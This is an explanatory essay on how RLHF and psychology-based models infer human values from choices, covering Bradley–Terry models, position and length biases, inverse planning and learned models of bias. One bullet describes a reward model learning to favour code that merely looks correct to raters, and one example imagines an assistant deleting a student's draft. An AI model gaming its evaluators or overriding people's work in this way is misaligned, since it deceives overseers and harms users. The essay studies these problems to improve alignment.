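# Cognitive science and AI models of human values: what psychology and neuroscience can and cannot contribute

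## What it takes to infer values from human choices

Value modelling means building a computational model of what a person or group wants, or judges right, for an AI system to act on. Companies that train chatbots already do a narrow version of this when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the system on the replies. Inferring values from those replies requires an assumption about how people's values lead to their answers. Cognitive science, which combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science to study the mind, is an obvious place to look for that assumption, but researchers disagree about how much it can contribute.

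Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to pay off her student loan early or put the money into savings, and it gives her two answers. Answer A is long and warm and recommends paying off the loan. Answer B compares two interest rates in four lines and recommends saving. She picks A. Perhaps she hates being in debt and would still hate it after checking the arithmetic. She may also have liked A's tone, taken its length as a sign of care, misread the interest rates, or read A closely and skimmed B. In every case, the training data record only that she chose A over B.

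### From picks to a reward function

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. Nobody can observe this function directly, so a system has to estimate it from what the person does. This is called reward inference. Inverse reinforcement learning does it by taking a record of someone's actions, such as their driving, and looking for a reward function under which those actions make sense.

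Comparisons are useful when people can recognise good behaviour but could not demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

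Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did it with a team of 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This data set had about 13,000 training prompts.
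2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, so that the answers people preferred got the higher numbers.
3. The researchers trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the third step, the reward model stands in for the contractors, so its errors about their preferences become part of the training target. The method worked well by its own measure, since contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

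### The rule that links reward to choice

Fitting a reward model takes a human model, an assumed rule by which a person's values and beliefs produce choices. RLHF normally uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often and their errors are random noise. For two options it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the answer with the higher reward. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either answer, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probabilities.

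The rule is much older than RLHF. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item in a set of paired comparisons a positive strength, p, and set the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 4 then beats one of strength 1 four times in five. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the ratio becomes the formula above with β = 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule from a general axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, connects this axiom to the Boltzmann-rational model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different model in 1927. As *Zeroth-Order Policy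 Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) explains, it splits an option's worth into a part that everyone shares and a private part that varies from person to person along a bell curve.

So AI researchers already use a psychological theory of choice, though a very simple one. Whether it holds for people comparing chatbot answers is "essentially an empirical question" (*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, 2023).

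Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives β(R(A) − R(B)) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, A is worth about 1.39 more than B. With β = 2, the same choices give a gap of about 0.69, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference to reach 80%. The choice rate determines only the product of β and the gap, and designers usually set β by convention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed value as the norm and uses 1.0 as its standard baseline.

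Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better. Adding this assumption to the example raises the gap inferred from the same votes at β = 1 to ln 5, about 1.61.

The 80% could describe either one person who wavers between A and B, or a hundred people of whom eighty firmly prefer A and twenty firmly prefer B. The formula treats these cases alike, so in the second it counts the twenty who prefer B as noise around the majority's reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out more generally that pooling many raters' comparisons produces a score that depends on a rule for combining their preferences, and that the sampling and the fitting procedure impose this rule without anyone having deliberately chosen it.

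### When part of the 80% is a bias

Random errors go in both directions, so a large sample reduces their effect. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, so it skews the results in the same direction however large the sample is.

Suppose A appeared first on the screen in every comparison, and people would have picked it only 60% of the time, rather than 80%, if it had appeared second. The log odds of picking A are then 1.39 when it appears first and 0.41 when it appears second. If appearing first gives either answer the same fixed advantage, the answers' own merits account for the midpoint, 0.90, and position accounts for the remaining 0.49. The Boltzmann-rational model has no term for position, so fitting it to the 80% figure with β = 1 gives a reward gap of 1.39, over a third of which comes from screen position rather than from how much people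 value A.

More votes would only narrow the uncertainty around the inflated estimate of 1.39. Changing β would not help either, because β rescales the whole gap and leaves position's share of it unchanged. A designer who knew about the position effect could shuffle the order. A would then win 70% of the time, and the inferred gap would be 0.85, which is close to right.

Those numbers are invented, and the most readily available measurements of position bias come from AI models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. When the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, they picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it examined. However, its tests varied the correct option's position in a list, and they do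 not show whether the models learned the bias from human raters.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's chat application tended to prefer longer answers in side-by-side votes. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can contain more of what the user asked for. Users also tended to favour answers that loaded more slowly, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign that the model was thinking. Researchers can't randomise length as they can the order of answers, because length is a property of the answer itself. Scale AI instead adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length, formatting and loading time, and ranks the models after adjusting for these differences.

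### What cognitive science might supply

Scale AI's correction relies on a rough estimate of how much more often people pick longer answers, and it uses no theory of the mind. Psychologists have documented many other regularities in behaviour, such as framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, and anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it.

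A model of mental processes would go further and describe how a rater reads two answers and chooses one. Perhaps she forms a view while reading the first answer, then skims the second for a reason to change her mind. If so, the position effect should be larger when answers are long or raters are tired. A designer could then predict the effect in settings where nobody had measured it, which would not be possible from a statistical regularity alone.

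Facts about the brain bear less directly on the problem. A recording might show which regions respond while the woman reads about her debt, but relating it to the reward gap would require a theory of which signals carry value and which carry habit, surprise or effort. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI systems that mirror human reasoning, responds to the claim that neural networks already think as people do because they resemble brains. It argues that researchers should align AI with human thinking at the cognitive level, "rather than at the analogous neurological level", so on this argument a network's resemblance to a brain does not establish that it reasons like a person.

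### Describing judgements and correcting them

People choose the first answer more often, but this fact alone doesn't show that the extra choices should be discounted. Discounting them requires a claim about which judgements are right, and that claim needs separate support. Hardly anyone would object to correcting for screen position. Correcting for length is harder to justify, because some people want their questions treated at length, and a correction that removes the effect of length also removes their preference.

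The loan is harder still. If the woman pays it off at a financial loss, one adviser will call that a mistake, and she may answer that she wants money for peace of mind. An experiment can measure how strongly she dislikes debt and whether she still dislikes it after seeing the figures. Calling the repayment a mistake requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a mistake or what ought to count as her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish descriptive from normative claims in their account of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. The claim that people roughly maximise a utility function is descriptive, while the claim that an AI system should satisfy a person's preferences is normative, so evidence against the first does not refute the second.

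Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely it is that bias produced a given choice, and they lower β where bias looks likely. Their method assumes that people have true preferences which bias hides, and they concede that letting a model overrule what people said risks paternalism. They defend the method on the grounds that it intervenes only where long-running experiments have shown people choosing less rationally. This defence holds for their opening example, in which most people judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Probability theory rules that answer out, but no comparable theorem shows which choices about student loans are irrational.

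*Cognitive Science* is a research agenda on human supervision from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its section on systematic error narrows the problem by assuming that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if the rater cannot see it. This assumption is reasonable for computer code that either runs or fails, but it offers little where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

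### The questions on the table in 2026

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* is a workshop proposal for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Two of its five organisers, Konstantinos Voudouris and Christopher Summerfield, are AISI researchers. In the proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain that their field has had little influence on how companies build the most advanced AI systems, seven years after Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to contribute. The proposal is a call for research and reports no experiments, but its four questions are a fair guide to what remains open.

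- **What is the target of alignment?** Values are hidden and depend on context, and they differ between people and cultures and change over time. Psychologists can chart this variation. Which of the varying values a system should follow is partly a normative matter.
- **How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones?** A rater who cannot tell whether a piece of code works will vote for the code that looks as if it does. A reward model fitted to those votes then learns what looks convincing.
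- **How does interacting with AI change people's values?** Reward inference usually assumes a fixed target, and a chatbot that people consult every day may move it.
- **What do human feedback signals measure?** This is the problem of the 80%. Voudouris and colleagues mention anchoring, the habit of stopping at the first acceptable option, and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option shifts the choice between two others. Context effects contradict Luce's axiom outright.

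*AI alignment is a human problem*, a companion paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that raters have limited attention and a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers hold five broad views on how psychology and neuroscience can help infer values from choices. Some think psychologists already have the model of human error that reward inference lacks, and that designers should build it in. Others would train flexible models on very large numbers of human choices, so that the models learn how people decide, including in ways no psychologist has named. A third group favours neuroscience, because explaining how brains produce wants and concerns would show where values come from. A fourth would have AI systems copy how people reason about right and wrong instead of fitting the choices people make. Sceptics reply that the same behaviour fits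 many different combinations of values and errors, and that even a complete description of a mind would not settle which of its tendencies are its values.

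## The view that psychology supplies the needed model of human error

Someone smokes every day, wishes they could quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that fits the Boltzmann-rational model to this person's behaviour will predict the next cigarette well, but it will also infer that the person values smoking more than not smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this case to argue that a model can predict people well and still fail to identify what they value. They want the human model to include the ways people fail to get what they want.

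The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People's choices depart from their own aims in systematic ways.
2. A system that ignores these departures will mistake some of them for values, because a repeated error looks like a preference.
3. Psychologists have described many of the departures, some of them precisely enough to write as equations.

If all three hold, a designer should build the psychologists' descriptions into the human model and let the system infer a person's values and errors together.

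More than fifty years of experiments support the first premise. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) find it remarkable that AI researchers kept assuming that people act almost optimally. They explain that this assumption leads to algorithms that scale to large problems and predict behaviour in new situations, and that until recently nobody had a general theory of error that could do the same. Screen position, which made up over a third of answer A's apparent advantage, is an example of the second premise. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

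### Running a planner backwards

The method behind this view is inverse planning, in which an observer works backwards from someone's actions to their goals, using a model of how goals produce actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. Their model starts with a planner. Given a goal and a map, it works out what each possible step would cost on the way to the goal, and it favours the cheaper steps, with random errors governed by β as in the Boltzmann-rational model. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

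P(goal | actions, map) ∝ P(actions | goal, map) × P(goal | map)

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right comes from the planner, and the second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a man walks all the way round a wall that has a gap in the middle. He is heading for either A or B, which seemed equally likely at the start, and the gap is a short cut only to B. If the planner takes the long way round 60% of the time when its goal is A and 10% of the time when its goal is B, the probability that he is heading for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

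Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of dots moving through mazes with three marked goals, pausing the animations to ask how likely each goal was. When a dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the dot's latest steps fitted both. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The researchers compared the ratings with three inverse planning models and a simple rule of thumb.

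| Assumption about the dot | Correlation with ratings made during the path | Correlation with ratings made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: it wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model. In the first experiment, its large errors all came from a small set of trials in which the latest steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. The correlations alone are therefore modest evidence that people understand others by working backwards from actions through a mental model of planning.

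The fitted values of β are more interesting for reward inference. The fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it needed a lower β, meaning a much noisier dot, to account for the same paths. A better model can make seemingly random behaviour look orderly, and advocates of psychological models hope to find the same in human choices generally.

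These planners know the whole maze and make no mistakes except random ones, so they could not represent the smoker.

### Temptation as an equation

Evans and colleagues gave the planner two systematic failings. It can hold false beliefs, and it can be time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes plans and later abandons them. The usual model of time inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that is D time steps away has a present value of

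V = r / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay.

Suppose k = 1 and a woman can choose between a reward of 5 at time 10 and a reward of 10 at time 13. At time 0 the smaller reward is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the larger one 10/14, or 0.71, so she plans to wait for the larger. At time 10 the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 5, while the larger is three steps away and worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she takes the smaller. Her preference flips at time 8, when both are worth 1.67. Under exponential discounting, each step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value, so the ratio between the two rewards' values would stay constant and her preference would not flip.

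At time 10, with β = 1 and a gap of 2.5 in favour of the smaller reward, she takes it 92% of the time. If a system has only these choices, fitting a Boltzmann-rational model without discounting gives the smaller reward a value 2.5 higher than the larger one, although apart from the delay it is worth 5 less to her. Fitting the same model to her choices at time 0 would give the opposite ranking, since she would then pick the larger reward 56% of the time. Adding exponential discounting does not solve the problem, because the strong impatience needed to explain her taking the smaller reward at time 10 would have made her prefer it at time 0 as well.

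A planner that discounts hyperbolically must also predict its own later choices, and Evans and colleagues used two versions. A naive planner assumes its future self will weigh rewards as it does now, so at time 0 it expects to still prefer the larger reward at time 10. A sophisticated planner expects its future self to measure delays from that later moment, so it foresees the reversal and tries to avoid being offered the smaller reward.

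They illustrated the difference with a small grid of streets containing two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model represents temptation by giving each place to eat one utility on arrival and another a step later.

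A candidate description of a person specifies what she believes about which places are open, how much she values each place, whether and how she discounts, the discount rate k, and how noisy her choices are. For each description in a grid of possibilities, the program computes how probable the observed walk would be and multiplies this by the description's prior probability. It then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives a probability for every combination of values, beliefs and biases.

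Alice's walk is informative because she gave in to temptation. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she gave in. Beth's walk is harder to interpret. She may have been avoiding temptation, but if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have gone there for noodles, not knowing it was closed.

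In a third case, someone ends up at the doughnut shop on two of three trips and at the café on the other. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because it explains one of the trips as an effort to avoid temptation and the others as giving in to it. Counting choices would instead suggest a preference for doughnuts.

Alice and Beth are fictional, so they have no real preferences to check. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with the judgements of human observers, reasoning that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in familiar situations.

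- In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks after seeing earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated four explanations and gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without having seen earlier trips. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation. Both put false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of time inconsistency.
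- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the café, against the model's probability of 0.59.

The third result is weaker than it looks. Its margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split, and the share of participants who hold a view is a different quantity from one model's confidence in it. The result still counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most. The first two experiments are better evidence that observers naturally explain odd behaviour by temptation and ignorance. None of the three experiments tests whether the observers, or the model, would be right about a real person, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard of comparison is a priority.

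### Risk as an equation

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, does for risky choices what hyperbolic discounting does for delayed ones. It has two parts, which Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, write out with typical parameter values. The value function measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now:

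v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each further pound matter a little less, and the 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small probabilities then count for more than they should and large ones for less. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%.

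With these numbers, a person values a 1% chance of winning £100 the same as a certain £3.72. A system that assumes she weighs probabilities correctly would infer from this that £100 is worth a hundred times as much to her as £3.72. Under prospect theory it is worth about eighteen times as much, and the rest of the inferred difference comes from her overweighting the 1% chance.

Loss aversion is harder to class as an error. The same person would refuse a coin toss that might cost her £100 unless she could win about £274. Perhaps she exaggerates how bad the loss would be and would hardly notice it a week later. But losing £100 may really hurt her more than winning £200 would please her. In that case the 2.25 is part of her values, and a system that removed it as a bias would take gambles for her that she does not want. The equation fits her choices equally well in either case.

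### Limited thought as a source of errors

Hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory are two of many psychological accounts of how people depart from rational choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a human model built from such accounts is only as good as the current state of psychology. If an important bias is missing, the system has to attribute its effects to something else, such as noise, a different bias or the person's values.

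Adding biases to the list also makes the inference harder. Ten biases that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, even before anyone estimates how strong each one is. Each added bias gives another possible explanation for the same behaviour, as the closed noodle shop did in Beth's case. A designer who wants a complete list therefore needs much more evidence about each person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the list with resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. They draw on work by psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths. On this account, a person chooses the way of thinking that gives the best result after accounting for the time and effort it takes, and many biases follow from that choice.

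A rater comparing two chatbot answers might pick the better one 90% of the time if she reads both closely, and 75% of the time if she reads the first and skims the second. Close reading improves her chances by 15 percentage points, so if she values a correct pick at 1, it is worthwhile only when she values avoiding the extra effort at less than 0.15. Above that value, skimming is a sensible use of her time, though it may produce a position bias that looks like carelessness. If this explains the bias, it should shrink when correct picks become more valuable to her.

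Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite similar explanations of well-known findings. People may overestimate extreme events because they imagine only a few possibilities and benefit from including the important ones. They may share false stories because checking takes attention, and act from habit because planning takes time. If these explanations are right, a designer can build in the assumption that people are more likely to use simple ways of thinking that take little effort than elaborate ones. This narrows the errors the system has to consider without the designer having to list each one.

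But we don't know how much the effort of thinking matters to a person. The rater would skim if a correct pick were worth 1 to her and the effort of close reading subtracted 0.2, and also if those values were 0.5 and 0.1. Her skimming therefore can't separate how much she cares about being correct from how much she minds the effort, much as choices couldn't separate β from the reward gap in the Boltzmann-rational model. Separating them requires choices in which both the payment for a correct pick and the difficulty of the comparison vary. Economists have a related method based on rational inattention, in which learning about a situation has a cost. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this method can recover a person's rewards and the cost of information together from choice data.

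### Planners that stop searching early

Researchers have worked this idea out most fully for planning. People seldom plan a whole task before they start. They think a few steps ahead, act, and think again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this habit into inverse planning. Their planner draws a random search budget, a limit on how many possible situations it may examine. It explores the promising ones first, with some randomness, and stops when it has used up the budget. It then carries out the partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

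The test case was a maze in which keys open locked doors, each key works once, and the goal is one of three coloured gems. A short-sighted player may use a key on the first door to the gem it wants and then have no key for a second door. In one such maze from a later study, the Boltzmann-rational model assigned a lower probability to the red gem being the goal when the player unlocked the first door towards it, because the red gem was now out of reach. The yellow gem, which needed no key, became more probable. Human observers saw at once that the player wanted the red gem and had made a mistake. The search-budget model gave the same result, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead makes this kind of mistake.

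In a pilot study with eight participants, the search-budget model's inferences across ten paths correlated at 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational version. The researchers also ran the model on the play of five people, who supplied 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way along a path, it ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze, where guessing would give 33%, and 73% of the time in a word puzzle with five possible goals. These results deserve more attention than the correlations because the model had to infer what real people were trying to do.

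The later study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), added slips of action, such as dropping a block, and temporary confusion about the goal. In its word puzzle, a player who wants to spell "pear" may stack the letters as "paer". People recognised the misspelling, while the Boltzmann-rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model correlated with observers' judgements at 0.87 in the gem maze (18 participants) and 0.86 in the word puzzle (27 participants).

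The model with the extra psychology did not always do best. In the gem maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on paths that contained only slips. In the word puzzle, the Boltzmann-rational model did well even on planning mistakes, probably because players corrected them within a move or two, so they looked like noise. The extra psychology seems to matter most when a mistake is long-lasting or irreversible, which is also when a person most needs an assistant that understands what they were trying to do.

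Banerjee and colleagues applied the same reasoning to attention. Their simulated driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. It tends to include an object when the improvement to the plan outweighs the effort of keeping the object in mind, but it can also habitually overlook certain things. A driver with a strong habit of ignoring ice heads straight over it and risks sliding into parked cars. An observer who assumed the driver noticed everything would have to conclude that it did not mind the risk.

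The researchers simulated 1,000 such drivers, each with a different mix of habits, and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a cone carried only a small penalty, but hitting a parked car ended the drive. Parked cars therefore mattered so much to a good plan that the simulated drivers mostly noticed them despite the habit, which left few traces in their driving. That is reassuring about ordinary driving, but it means that the driving record may contain little warning of the rare lapse that causes a crash.

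Other recent work extends the method. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) describes systems that use language models to approximate how people act in complicated household settings. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing situations in which a person's behaviour will best reveal how they think.

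### What the planner models take for granted

The studies of gems and word puzzles gave the observer a short list of possible goals. As Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues acknowledge, people pursue an unlimited variety of goals, many of them only as a means to something else. Alanqary and colleagues also assumed that the player and the observer understand the maze in the same way, so their model would misread a player who wrongly believed that a door was open. Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs, but their planner can think ahead without limit. Each model covers errors that another leaves out, so a designer still has to choose which limits to include, and this brings back some of the trouble with lists.

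In their work on attention-aware inverse planning, Banerjee and colleagues assumed they knew a driver's rewards when they estimated the driver's habits, but a system that learns values has to estimate the rewards too.

Most resource-rational models also use a single number for how much a person wants each outcome and merely subtract a penalty for thinking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one number is enough. Someone choosing between a democracy in which they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. A model with a single scale can represent that person's hesitation only as noise or slow thinking.

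Finally, separating errors from values requires deciding which choices to trust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality partly because it gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, and so ties their preferences to how they would act if they were more reflective and better informed. This is a normative assumption that many people would accept, but some would rather keep a spontaneous preference than the one they reach by deliberating.

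de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a man called Ben who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf, perhaps because he wants anchovies and perhaps because he thinks it is tuna. If the system already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake, and he would be glad to have it pointed out. De Font-Reaulx also considers a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it does little harm. Here the system may have correctly inferred what the person wants, what they believe and what they would want if they knew the facts. It still has to act on either the present desire or the better-informed one, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should be.

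## The view that models of human choice should be learned from data

Some researchers would rather learn a model of human choice from records of people's choices than write psychological assumptions into it by hand. A large neural network can represent almost any pattern of choice, so with enough records it should learn people's systematic errors on its own. How well this works depends on how much data it needs and whether a model that predicts choices well also helps to identify values.

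### Learning the planner and the rewards together

A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A system that attributed the lateness to hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show the danger of building in the wrong bias, and then test whether a program could learn the bias.

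Their program represents the person's planner as a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each move. If the rewards are known, the program can adjust the network until its moves match the person's, and if the network is known, it can adjust the rewards in the same way. Adjusting both at once fails without further assumptions, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative.

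Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For Algorithm 1, they also assumed that the designer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The algorithm learned a model of the person's planning from 7,000 such tasks, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. For Algorithm 2, which needs no known rewards, they assumed that the person plans nearly optimally. It started with a network that imitated a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together over 8,000 tasks.

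These tests used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, two were hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an assistant would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

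| How the program modelled the planner | Average over all twelve | Optimal planner without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% |

On average, learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The exact calculation in the last row did better than both on all six noise-free planners, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%, although five of the six had biases that it ignored. The network's imprecise planning lowered its score more than learning the bias raised it. But the exact calculation scored below 9% on the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident planners, which is why its average is so low.

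Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed and concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on known human biases.

### Theory as a head start

Researchers have held competitions to find the model that best predicts how people choose between gambles. The 2015 competition had only 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing, which is very little for a neural network to learn from. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, got round the shortage by having the network learn from a theory first:

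1. They generated about 100,000 new gambling problems and used a psychological model called BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble. BEAST starts from a gamble's expected value and adjusts it for four tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret.
2. They trained a network to reproduce BEAST's predictions.
3. They continued the training, in very small steps, on the competition's records of human choices.

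A network trained only on the human choices typically mispredicted the share of people choosing a gamble by roughly 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST and 7 for the network that learned from BEAST first. These figures are the square roots of the models' mean squared errors. No model based on prospect theory reached the competition's top ten.

Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems from online workers to test whether theory still helps when data are plentiful. With 1% of the training problems, roughly a hundred, the typical error was 13 points with the head start from theory and 20 without it. With all the training problems, the error was 9.7 points either way.

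So enough data made up for the lack of a theory. But each problem had only about 16 participants, and the models predicted what share of them would choose each gamble. A system trying to learn one person's values has far fewer choices to learn from, all made by that person, which is closer to the situation in which the head start mattered.

Theorists can also use a large data set to find what they have missed. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and it independently learned the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory. It also revealed that the value people put on an outcome depends on the context in ways that nobody had yet formalised.

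### Using a network to correct a theory

Researchers usually improve a theory by looking at the cases it predicts worst. In a very large data set, many of those cases are flukes. If the noise is independent of the theory's errors,

average (data − theory)² = average (truth − theory)² + variance of the noise

Suppose 16 people face each problem and are evenly split on average. Chance alone then moves the observed share choosing each option by about 12.5 percentage points. If the theory is typically wrong by 5 points, the average squared gap between theory and data is 25 + 156 = 181, and 86% of it is noise. If a network trained on thousands of problems is typically wrong by 4 points, in ways unrelated to the theory's errors, the average squared gap between theory and network is 25 + 16 = 41, and most of it comes from the theory's mistakes.

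This reasoning underlies scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) set out in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They train a network on the data, compare a simple theory with the network's predictions, add to the theory whatever it seems to lack, and repeat until the two agree.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this approach on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Of about forty million decisions collected, they used the 15.2 million that set one group of pedestrians against another. In their theory, they gave each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a utility and added up the utilities on each side. They subtracted a penalty for having to swerve and another for crossing illegally, then turned the totals into choice probabilities with the same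 rule that RLHF uses. The theory had 22 adjustable numbers, while the neural network they compared it with had over 3,000. The theory predicted decisions better when the two were trained on small samples, but the network did better with large ones.

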